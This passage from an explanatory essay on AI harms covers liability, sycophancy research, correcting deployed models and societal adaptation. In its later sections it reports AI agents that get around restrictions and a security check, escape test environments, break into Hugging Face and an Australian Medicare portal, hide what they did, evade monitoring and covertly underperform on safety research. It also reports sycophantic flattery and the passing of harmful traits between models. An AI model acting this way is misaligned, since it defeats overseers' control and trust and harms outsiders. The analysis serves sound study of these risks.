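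Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top". The tracker is too new for anyone to know whether buyers will act on it, but it should work much better for some hazards than for others. A company that hires an agent to do its accounts wants one that doesn't cheat. The tracker also scores safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, which iAfrica reports weaken under sustained pressure, but the company has far less reason to care about those because the victims of somebody else's weapon would mostly be outsiders.

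### When customers prefer the harmful version

Better information also does little if customers like the fault. The Decoder describes someone who asked whether it was all right to leave their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. The answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the park's lack of bins unfortunate.

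Researchers call this *sycophancy*, meaning excessive agreement or flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how common it was in 11 models and ran two experiments on its effects. The journal version, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), added a third. The researchers selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post selected, the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be more or less sycophantic.

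In two of the experiments, participants imagined having written one of these posts and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI. In the remaining experiment, participants described a real quarrel from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to approve or to disapprove of whatever the participant had done. Afterwards, participants in all three experiments rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour.

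| Effect of the flattering reply, compared with the disapproving one | Warm or machine-like style | Person or AI as the supposed source | Live chat about a real quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | Up 62% | Up 43% | Up 25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | Down 28% | Down 21% | Down 10% |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read a flattering one.

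Participants nevertheless preferred the flattering replies. They rated them 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and trusted their source more. In both the style experiment and the live chat, they also said they were 13 percent more likely to come back with similar questions. Many called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair".

Customer choice can therefore reward the harm. The user is pleased, so the developer keeps a customer, and the friend who never gets an apology isn't a customer. The user may also be worse off if she loses the friend, but she is unlikely to blame a chatbot she considers fair. Developers also train models partly on users' ratings, so a preference for flattery can shape the next model even if nobody at the company wants it to.

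However, the researchers told the disapproving chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so people may well prefer flattery to a scolding and still prefer tactful honesty to both. The scolding may also explain some of the difference in willingness to apologise. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval. The live chats were also about deliberately ambiguous quarrels, so some participants who felt no need to apologise may have been right. The experiments measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, which may differ from what they did a week later.

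Visible flattery can also hurt a developer. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a notably flattering ChatGPT update after a public backlash. Cheng and colleagues suggest that users' preferences might change if they recognized the flattery. But telling people that a reply came from an AI didn't help. They thought less of the advice, yet it influenced them just as much. The researchers conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem. They didn't study a market, but it is hard to see what would push developers to fix flattery too mild to cause a backlash.

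### Making developers pay for the damage

Courts can make developers pay for the losses they cause outsiders. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that this suits AI better than Pigou's tax does. A tax works well for carbon dioxide because economists can estimate the damage from a tonne of it but can't trace a particular flood to a particular power station. With AI, nobody knows how much risk a given training run creates, but once a system has hurt someone, a court can often trace the injury to that system and its developer.

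Someone injured by an AI system in the United States usually has to show that the developer was careless. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* explains that this is difficult because the victim has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and "don't release the system" doesn't count. Weil would apply *strict liability* to some AI harms, under which the developer pays even if it was careful. As he points out in *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law already holds people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger to this standard.

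One objection is that the company responsible may be too small to pay. A start-up with $5 million can't lose more than $5 million. If its product has a 1 percent chance of doing $1 billion of damage, the expected harm is $10 million, but the start-up's own expected loss is only $50,000, so it won't spend much on prevention. Weil proposes compulsory insurance. An insurer that has to cover the whole $1 billion will charge at least $10 million. A start-up that can't afford the policy will have to make the product safer or keep it off the market.

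Insurance doesn't work for catastrophes too large for any insurer to cover, so Weil wants courts to charge developers for that risk after a near miss. He imagines an AI system that deceives and pressures people into joining a drug trial and hides this from its operators. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. A jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Each participant would then receive an extra $20 million, so that the developer pays for the risk it took as well as the harm it did.

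The award in this example would make a developer cautious enough only if a near miss were certain to happen and end in court. A developer that puts the chance of that at 1 in 10 expects to pay only $200 million for imposing a $2 billion risk. The award would have to be ten times larger to make up the difference, and courts already dislike awards that are many times the actual damage. They also require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, and Weil finds no precedent for basing such damages on a disaster that didn't happen. He thinks legislation is a likelier route than the courts. He also concedes that the scheme does little about dangers that give no warning, and that developers might find it cheapest to prevent small, embarrassing failures without making a catastrophe any less likely.

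Another worry, raised by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, is that strict liability would hinder innovation. Weil replies that, if courts apply it properly, it stops only products whose risks exceed their expected benefits. But it can also stop worthwhile ones when much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. Suppose an AI tool does $100 million of good and $50 million of harm, but its developer can earn only $30 million from it. If the developer has to pay for all the harm, it will cancel a tool that is worth having. Weil accepts that such benefits exist, and would rather subsidise them than let developers off paying for harm. In this example, any subsidy above $20 million would save the tool, but a government would have to recognise which tools deserve one.

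### Suing on behalf of millions

Liability does nothing for the 50 million people who each lost $2 unless they can sue together. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) examines whether AI makes this easier. A court will usually allow a class action only if the members' claims have enough in common. When one algorithm replaces thousands of separate human decisions, everyone affected can point to the same algorithm. But when a chatbot replaces a standard leaflet, each customer has a different conversation and may get a different answer to the same question. One trial could settle the matter if the billing assistant charged all 50 million people by the same faulty formula, but a court might have to read 50 million conversations if the assistant misled each person in a different way.

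Companies can dispute even the first kind of case. RealPage sells software that helps landlords set rents, and tenants have accused it and its clients of unlawfully coordinating prices. The defendants reply that the software only recommends rents, and that each landlord is free to reject the recommendations.

Proving the cause is often even harder. Suppose 1,000 of a chatbot's million users would have fallen ill anyway, and its bad advice raises that number to 1,100. The chatbot has made 100 people ill, but any one of the 1,100 would probably have fallen ill without it. None of them can show that it was more likely than not to blame, so each of them would lose if they sued alone.

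Wilf-Townsend suggests that AI could sometimes supply the missing proof. If a negligently designed tool missed tumours in many patients' scans, experts could run the same scans through a sound tool to see which patients it would have diagnosed correctly. Courts might not accept this, because American judges have long been wary of statistical evidence in class actions. A legislature can also change what victims have to prove. It can make developers liable for how they built a system, which is the same for every victim, or make it unlawful to use a certain kind of tool on people, whatever the tool decides about them.

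Legal scholars disagree about how much class actions can achieve. Nguyen and Porter argue that class actions have filled a gap because neither Congress nor regulators can keep up with AI. Chang argues that in copyright cases against AI developers, courts can't properly approve the vast majority of proposed classes seeking actual damages.

State governments can sue as well, and they don't need a victim with a claim large enough to pay a lawyer. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they filed separately but shared the same lawyers and much of the text, which presumably made each case cheaper.

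Whether it is worth suing over a chatbot's flattery depends on who is hurt and how badly. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes twelve cases against OpenAI that a California court is handling together. The plaintiffs say ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and they blame its "sycophantic design" among other things. They may face long disputes over causation and over whether a chatbot is legally a product, but they have suffered enough to make suing worthwhile. Someone who drifted away from a friend after a few agreeable conversations with a chatbot has not suffered enough to justify a lawsuit, and may not have a case anyway. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* cites a ruling on online gambling that New York's product liability law requires a physical injury.

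*Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, by Arbel, Tokson and Lin, proposes an approach that suits harms like hers better. It argues that governments should regulate AI before it does damage, with lawsuits as one tool among several. Cheng and colleagues propose a rule of this kind that would require developers to measure, before releasing a model, how much it flatters people. The rule would work even if no user ever had a reason to complain.

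## Checking whether a later fix can reach the harm

A company may have good reason to fix a fault and still fail because it finds out too late, because it cannot change every copy of the software, or because nobody can undo the damage. Later correction takes five steps. If the first four each have an 80 percent chance of success, the last has a 50 percent chance, and the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is about 20 percent.

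| Step | Chance that it succeeds | Chance that it and all earlier steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices the harm | 80% | 80% |
| Somebody traces it to its cause | 80% | 64% |
| Whoever can fix the cause acts | 80% | 51% |
| The fix reaches every copy in use | 80% | 41% |
| Somebody repairs the effects on the victims | 50% | 20% |

The fix completely stops new harm 41 percent of the time and also repairs the old harm only 20 percent of the time, although no single step looks hopeless.

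In practice the steps are rarely independent. A fault that causes public outrage is easy to notice and trace, and the company will hurry to fix it. Suppose half of all faults are conspicuous, and for these the first four steps always succeed and the last succeeds 70 percent of the time. For the other half, which are obscure, each of the first four steps succeeds 60 percent of the time and the last succeeds 30 percent of the time. The average for each step is the same as in the table, but the chance of a full correction rises from 20 to 37 percent. That chance is 70 percent for the conspicuous faults and about 4 percent for the obscure ones. People who trust in later correction are probably thinking of the conspicuous faults, since those make the news.

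Anyone applying this to a real case should estimate how likely each step is *given that the earlier ones have succeeded*. Multiplying those probabilities gives the chance that every step succeeds, whether or not the steps are independent.

A harm can be hard to trace even when everybody can see it. In the painkiller example, a hospital might notice more patients with liver damage but not know that a chatbot was involved. The cause may also lie outside the model. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, used reports in the AI Incident Database to identify six ways AI does harm. It warns that fixing models alone could miss failures of human oversight and harms that come from how organisations build AI into their work. If a hospital's nurses have no time to check an AI tool's suggestions, retraining the tool won't give them more time. CSET recommends comprehensive incident reporting, which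 should help people notice and trace harms but can't make anyone act on them.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply but can't yet tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

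For example, oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to make engines run smoothly, and carmakers then designed engines around the new fuel. By the 1970s there was strong evidence that the lead was harming children, but to remove it, oil companies had to adapt their refineries and drivers had to replace their cars. The United States didn't ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996. The case also shows that ignorance isn't always the problem, because several public health experts warned against the additive at a government conference in 1925.

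Collingridge recommended introducing new technology in small steps and choosing designs that are easy to alter, so that people find mistakes before they become hard to correct. He didn't think people should avoid a technology until somebody proves it safe. OpenAI's practice of learning from each release follows similar reasoning. But how easily people can reverse a decision also depends on what else they changed when they adopted the technology. A clinic that tries an AI booking system alongside its receptionists can drop it in an afternoon. If the clinic has dismissed the receptionists, it may need months to hire and train new ones, even if the developer withdraws the faulty system at once.

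The dilemma is a tendency, and there is often a period when people know enough about a harm to fix it and can still do so. If a harm becomes clear after six months and businesses take two years to become dependent on the technology, there are eighteen months in which to fix it. If the harm takes three years to become clear, there is no such period. Harms that build up slowly over many conversations are therefore especially hard to fix in time, because people may come to rely on a chatbot long before researchers can detect its effects on them.

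### OpenAI withdraws a flattering update

OpenAI's fastest well-documented correction was to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company began rolling out an update on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

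OpenAI had tested the update before release, and the results mostly looked good. A small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions, which it now says was the wrong decision.

Its explanation of the cause suggests why the tests failed. Several changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they seem to have made the model flatter users. One of them trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Users' approval therefore probably helped to create the fault and then helped it pass the final test. A test that shares a bias with the training is much less useful as a check.

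The first four steps of the chain all succeeded within days, partly because ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own systems, so the company could replace the model for everyone without asking anybody to install anything. For the last step, OpenAI promised new tests and said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, but it described no attempt to find or help people who had acted on the bad advice. Replacing the model would not undo their actions, such as sending an angry resignation letter with ChatGPT's encouragement.

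Nobody knows how many such people there were. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, gave a figure of 500 million weekly ChatGPT users. If one in 100,000 of them made a serious mistake because of the update, that would be 5,000 people. OpenAI could in principle have sent every user a warning, but identifying those most at risk would have meant searching private conversations, which many users would have disliked.

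The rollback also probably didn't rid GPT-4o of flattery, since OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in the model for some time before April. When the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that they missed the old model, and OpenAI gave it back to paying customers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT only in February 2026, more than nine months after the rollback. Users' attachment to the model had made it harder to withdraw, much as Collingridge would have predicted. OpenAI could still have switched it off at any time, so the delay came from reluctance rather than a technical obstacle.

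### Pausing a model that kept looking for a way round

OpenAI's next example of later correction, described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), involved a model that only some of its staff could use. The model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

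In one test, the model was competing to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, an internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions told entrants to post on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its closed test environment and then posted on GitHub. In another case, it deliberately got past a security check and openly said it was doing so. OpenAI's existing tests had missed both problems, partly because each action could look acceptable by itself.

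The company paused access to the model and made several changes:

- It turned the failures it had seen into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work.
- It gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing, and more control over it.

Staff then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access. When it published its account several weeks later, on 20 July 2026, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

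This is a good example of how later correction should work. Few people had the model, all of them worked for the company that made it, and the company stopped to make repairs before letting them continue. The evidence that the repairs worked is weaker. The new tests came from failures OpenAI had already seen, so the model could pass them and still misbehave in some new way. OpenAI acknowledges that a replay doesn't always provoke the same behaviour. It also graded its own work, and its idea of low severity is debatable. One failure the safeguards missed was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop, and it did no damage only because it timed out.

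Even with so few users, the fix didn't reach every copy of what the model had produced. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other people in the contest had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's model Opus 4.7 that built on it. The copying was harmless because the post described a better way to train a small model. If the post had contained somebody's medical records, OpenAI would have closed it too late to keep them private.

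The company also continued to have trouble with its agents. Bensinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that in July, OpenAI agents escaped from a secure test, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done. In August, OpenAI paused some model development, partly to make sure it could monitor the models. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it warned that this model too sometimes tried to evade monitoring. Whichever models were responsible, fixing one set of failures had not made the company's agents safe in general.

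### A breach that took 83 days to report

On the day OpenAI published its account of the long-running model, it didn't know that another of its agents had already broken into an Australian government website. The advocacy groups' lawsuit mentions this incident as the breach of a healthcare database. The agent, which ran on an unreleased model, was researching medical spending for an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it found a way into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system.

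The dates below are in Australian time. Most come from a timeline of government emails and text messages in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The last comes from *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
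| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has heard by now | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach | 97 |

The longest delay came before anyone noticed the Medicare breach. The government's systems failed to detect it, and OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face break-in led the company to review billions of past test and training runs.

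OpenAI then took about another four weeks to tell the government. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Investigating first is reasonable if a false alarm would do a lot of damage, but here an early warning would have taken the agency little more than a few hours to check. OpenAI sent its message to an address meant for security tips from the public, where it sat unread for almost 36 hours. The agency's cybersecurity staff then took several days to confirm the problem, so the government was also responsible for part of the delay.

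The direct harm seems to have been small. The portal holds statistics on healthcare use, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The agent read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. The delay could still have mattered a great deal. The weakness that let the agent in was apparently still there in September, so for nearly three months anyone else who found it could have used it, and the people who could have fixed it didn't know it existed.

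OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company will now notify those affected immediately, is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, and will monitor new models more closely during training. Immediate notice would have cut the 83 days to about 54. Only better monitoring can shorten the rest, and it is harder to deliver than prompt notice.

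The case also complicates the idea that later correction means repair after release, because nobody had released this model. A developer that withholds a model from the public can still harm outsiders if it gives the model internet access during testing.

### Nobody can recall published weights

OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update because it kept the model on its own systems. Some developers instead publish their models' weights for anyone to download. These *open-weight* models are cheap to run and easy to adapt. The developer can delete its own copy and publish a better version, but it can't delete the copies on other people's computers and may not even know who has them.

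A recall then depends on each user hearing about the fault, caring about it and switching. If half of those still using a faulty version replace it each year, an eighth of the original users will still have it after three years. Anyone who wants the fault, such as a criminal whose requests the model fails to refuse, will keep the old version. Users may also have built new models from the faulty one under other names, and these can have the same fault.

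Open weights make some parts of correction easier. Outside researchers can examine the model closely and trace the cause of a fault, and skilled users can repair it without waiting for the developer. A hospital that runs its own copy is also safe from a bad update that a company pushes to everyone overnight. But if a fix has to reach every copy, publishing the weights removes the only reliable way to deliver it.

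Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, raised a related worry in November 2026, when they published an investigation into American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. As Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, they warned that once the models become entrenched, removing them would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. They compared the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecoms companies whose products ended up in American networks.

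The chairs' estimate deserves some caution because it is a forecast and they were arguing for restrictions. Replacing a model can be much easier than replacing equipment on thousands of phone masts. A company that uses a model only to summarise customer complaints might switch in a week. But a company that has adapted a model to its own data and tested its products with it would have to repeat much of that work. The chairs also found that no American open-weight model matched the Chinese ones on price and performance, which would make switching more expensive.

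Their investigation gives two more reasons to expect removal to be slow. The first is that the extent of the models' use is hard to track, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, so a government that ordered a recall wouldn't know when it was complete. The second is that some of the models are built into other products. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, the American coding platform Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A business that banned Kimi by name might keep using Composer 2 without realising it was based on Kimi. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing such models out, which suggests that removal is possible when a company knows which models it uses and wants to replace them.

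### Can a fault pass from one model to its replacement?

Withdrawing a model may not remove a fault if the developer has already used that model to train the next one. The new model may imitate visible faults, such as flattery, so a careful developer will filter them out of the training data. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that filtering may not be enough. They called the effect *subliminal learning*, and showed it with an experiment that goes roughly like this:

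1. Researchers tell a language model, the "teacher", that it loves a certain animal, such as owls.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random numbers, and throw away any reply that contains anything except numbers.
3. They train a "student" on those numbers. The student is a copy of the same original model, without the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

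In one case the share of answers naming owls rose from 12 to about 60 percent, though the student model was trained only on numbers. More worryingly, teacher models that had learned to give harmful answers also passed on some of that tendency through numbers, even after the researchers removed those with bad associations, such as 666.

The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student shared a *base model*, the model that developers start from before further training. A toy model with two adjustable weights, u and v, shows why sharing one might matter. Suppose the numbers it writes depend on 2u + v, and its preference for owls depends on u + 2v. Both weights start at zero. The teacher's weights have moved to u = 1 and v = 2, so its number score, 2u + v, is 4 and its owl score, u + 2v, is 5.

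We then train the student until its number score is also 4. Training changes u twice as fast as v, because u has twice the effect on the numbers, and it stops at u = 1.6 and v = 0.8. The student's owl score is then 1.6 + 1.6, or 3.2. Training targeted only the number score, but it also changed the owl score because both depend on the same weights.

A student from another base model might write numbers in the same way but have an owl score of u − 2v. The same training would then produce the same weights and an owl score of 1.6 − 1.6, or zero. Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that very small training steps won't move a student in the opposite direction from its teacher if the student starts from the same weights and learns to imitate the teacher, whatever the training data.

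A developer that finds a harmful bias in a model might withdraw the model, remove every biased sentence from the text it wrote, and train a replacement on the rest. If both models were built on the same base model, the replacement could still learn the bias from text that looks innocent. Rereading the text wouldn't reveal the bias, so the developer would have to test the new model for it directly.

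Later work suggests that the effect is real but fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Schrodi and colleagues that traced the effect to the few places where the teacher and student would have chosen different numbers. The effect disappeared when Schrodi and colleagues excluded those places from training. Nief and colleagues tested LoRA, a widely used method that saves computing resources by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. The effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size, weakened when they were very small or very large, and disappeared when the researchers retrained all the weights. It never appeared for some animals, such as dolphins, or in one family of models, Llama 3.1.

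The wording around the numbers also made a large difference. In one test, the teacher's favourite animal was the wolf, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Every training example opened with a line telling the student it was ChatGPT. When the test questions opened with the same line, up to 97.9 percent of the student's answers mentioned wolves. With no opening line, the figure was 13 percent, and with a line telling the student it was Qwen, it was below 1 percent. Before training, it had been 8.9 percent.

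Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way for traits to spread. If so, a fault is less likely to survive through it than through plain imitation or reuse of the flawed data and goals that produced the fault. But their experiments covered only fairly small open-weight models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through a service whose methods OpenAI doesn't disclose. The sensitivity to wording also makes the effect easier to miss in testing. Someone who questioned the wolf-loving student without the opening line would have seen 13 percent and concluded that little had changed.

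A developer can lower the risk by recording which models have trained on which outputs, and by starting the replacement from a different base. These steps still leave some mistakes in place, because Kim and colleagues found that good models tend to share mistakes no matter who builds the models. The tools used for correction may also have faults. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, recounts OpenAI's November 2026 report that one of its models had covertly done worse on some safety research and that the company's monitors mostly missed it.

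### How much harm can a fix still prevent?

For a harm that arrives at a steady rate, three figures give a rough answer: the time until the fix, T; the time people would otherwise have gone on using the faulty system, L; and the share of copies that the fix reaches, c. The share of the total harm that the fix prevents is:

c × (1 − T/L)

Suppose the chatbot that gives bad painkiller advice would stay in use for two years. If the developer runs the chatbot on its own systems, a fix can reach every copy. If the developer has published the weights, perhaps 40 percent of users will install the fixed version.

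| Share of the harm prevented | Fix after 3 months | Fix after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Developer runs the model (c = 1) | 87.5% | 50% |
| Published weights (c = 0.4) | 35% | 20% |

A quick fix to a model with published weights prevents less harm than a slow fix to a model the developer runs, so for harms like this one, control over the copies can matter more than the speed of the fix.

These figures assume that a fix comes at all. If the developer runs the model and has only a 41 percent chance of getting through the first four steps, as in the first table, a fix planned for three months prevents about 36 percent of the harm on average, instead of 87.5 percent. A developer who promises to fix problems quickly is usually thinking of the higher figure.

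How much harm a fix prevents also depends on when the harm occurs. If most users ask about painkillers in the first month and never ask again, a fix after three months prevents almost nothing. If new harm grows by 10 percent a month because the chatbot is gaining users, only about 4 percent of the two-year total occurs in the first three months, so a fix at that point can prevent nearly all of it. But when existing harm causes more harm, as wrong credit marks can, someone also has to remove the marks from the files.

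Harm that the fix fails to prevent may still be repairable. A billing company can refund an overcharge in full, with interest. A lender can reconsider an application it wrongly refused, though the applicant may have lost the house she wanted. Nobody can make a leaked medical record private again or bring back a patient who died from the wrong dose. For harms like these, the last step of the chain cannot succeed, however quickly the company completes the other four, so the only protection is prevention.

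## Judging whether society can adapt in time

When a developer can't undo a harm, other people may still learn to prevent it. Banks can delay suspicious transfers, schools can change their exams, and parents can find out which chatbots to keep off a child's phone. These changes take time, so whether they work depends on how fast the harm spreads.

### The case for having enough time

In the essay "AI as Normal Technology", published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. Researchers first invent a method, such as the language model, then companies build products with it, and finally people adopt the products and change how they work. A method can improve quickly, but the later stages move only as fast as people and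 organisations can change. Nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had barely affected productivity statistics. Factories gained much from it only after their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on statistical techniques that are decades old. To explain the caution, they point to a tool for predicting sepsis made by Epic, an American supplier of hospital software. The tool did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics,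 which are a treatment for sepsis.

Epic's tool shows why hospitals should be slow to adopt such software, but it doesn't show that they are, since hundreds of them were already using it when outside researchers found out how badly it worked. Narayanan and Kapoor also say the EU's AI Act slows adoption, but its duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet.

They want governments to use the time to build *resilience*, the capacity to absorb a shock and recover from it. Their proposals include early warning systems, compulsory reporting of AI failures, protection for whistleblowers and support for a free press. Most of these need a new government decision, so they wouldn't count as self-correction. The essay therefore argues that society will have time to adapt but leaves open whether it will use that time.

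### Is adoption really slow?

Adoption of generative AI looks slower when measured by hours of use than by number of users. A study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but this use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Averaged over all workers, that is 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week.

Figures from early 2026 mostly fit their view. The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* reports that 38 percent of employees told Gallup in the last quarter of 2025 that their workplace had integrated AI, about the same as in the previous quarter. In a large survey by the National Bureau of Economic Research, 80 percent of firms said AI was having no effect on their productivity or employment. Even Sam Altman called the spread of AI "sort of surprisingly slow". In November 2026, the historian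 of technology Lee Vinsel still found people's adoption of generative AI so ordinary that he called it boring in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*.

However, these surveys are now about a year old, and averages don't show which occupations are changing fastest. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI's effect on real software engineering was modest. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) was telling machine learning researchers that their field was the first to face the question of how to adapt, because AI was advancing so rapidly in programming and AI research.

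Slow adoption also offers little protection once people have adopted a product. OpenAI's flattering update reached ChatGPT's users within two days because they were already in the habit of using the chatbot. Similarly, a company might spend five years introducing an AI assistant, then get a new fault overnight through an update.

Narayanan and Kapoor have narrowed the argument. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is normal at all. He accepted their view of jobs but thought AI's dangers could justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, that slow adoption limits AI's effect on jobs but does not limit misuse. A criminal can start using a new model the day it comes out, while a company has to retrain its staff before AI can do its accounts.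 Their case that society can cope with misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on how much governments invest in resilience.

They have changed their emphasis on two other points. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they conceded that they should have recommended resilience against diffuse harms as well as catastrophes. AI companions and the delusions that some users develop had surprised most observers. They also wrote that AI research was nowhere near *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and that outside bottlenecks would limit its effects anyway. By July 2026 Narayanan was saying that the framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurs, though he wasn't worried about it. In a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind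 Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he still expected AI to change the world over decades.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects that Narayanan and Kapoor conclude too quickly from the gradual arrival of AI's effects that AI resembles earlier technologies. The worry is reasonable because AI systems may eventually do much of the work of fitting AI into an organisation, whereas electric motors couldn't redesign a factory. Adoption could therefore be slow for years and then speed up.

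It helps to ask whether a harm can occur only after organisations adopt AI. Insurance clerks won't lose their jobs to AI until insurers have reorganised their offices, but a gang that imitates people's voices to steal money needs only the software.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways society can adapt. Each acts at a different point in the chain from an AI ability to its use, then to a first harm, and then to wider damage. *Avoidance* makes a potentially harmful use less likely, *defence* stops the use from doing harm, and *remedy* limits the damage afterwards.

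| Response | Example: a scammer imitates a grandson's voice and asks for money |
|---|---|
| Avoidance | Police arrest scammers, so fewer people try it |
| Defence | The family agrees on a password, or the bank holds the transfer for a day |
| Remedy | The bank refunds the grandmother |

The three can support one another. Since October 2024, Britain has required banks to refund most people whom scammers trick into transferring money, which gives banks a reason to pay for better defences.

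Bernardi and colleagues contrast these responses with attempts to control the ability itself, for instance by training a model to refuse or by limiting who can use it. Such control gets harder as equally capable models become cheaper to build and more developers can afford to build them, so society then has to rely more on adaptation.

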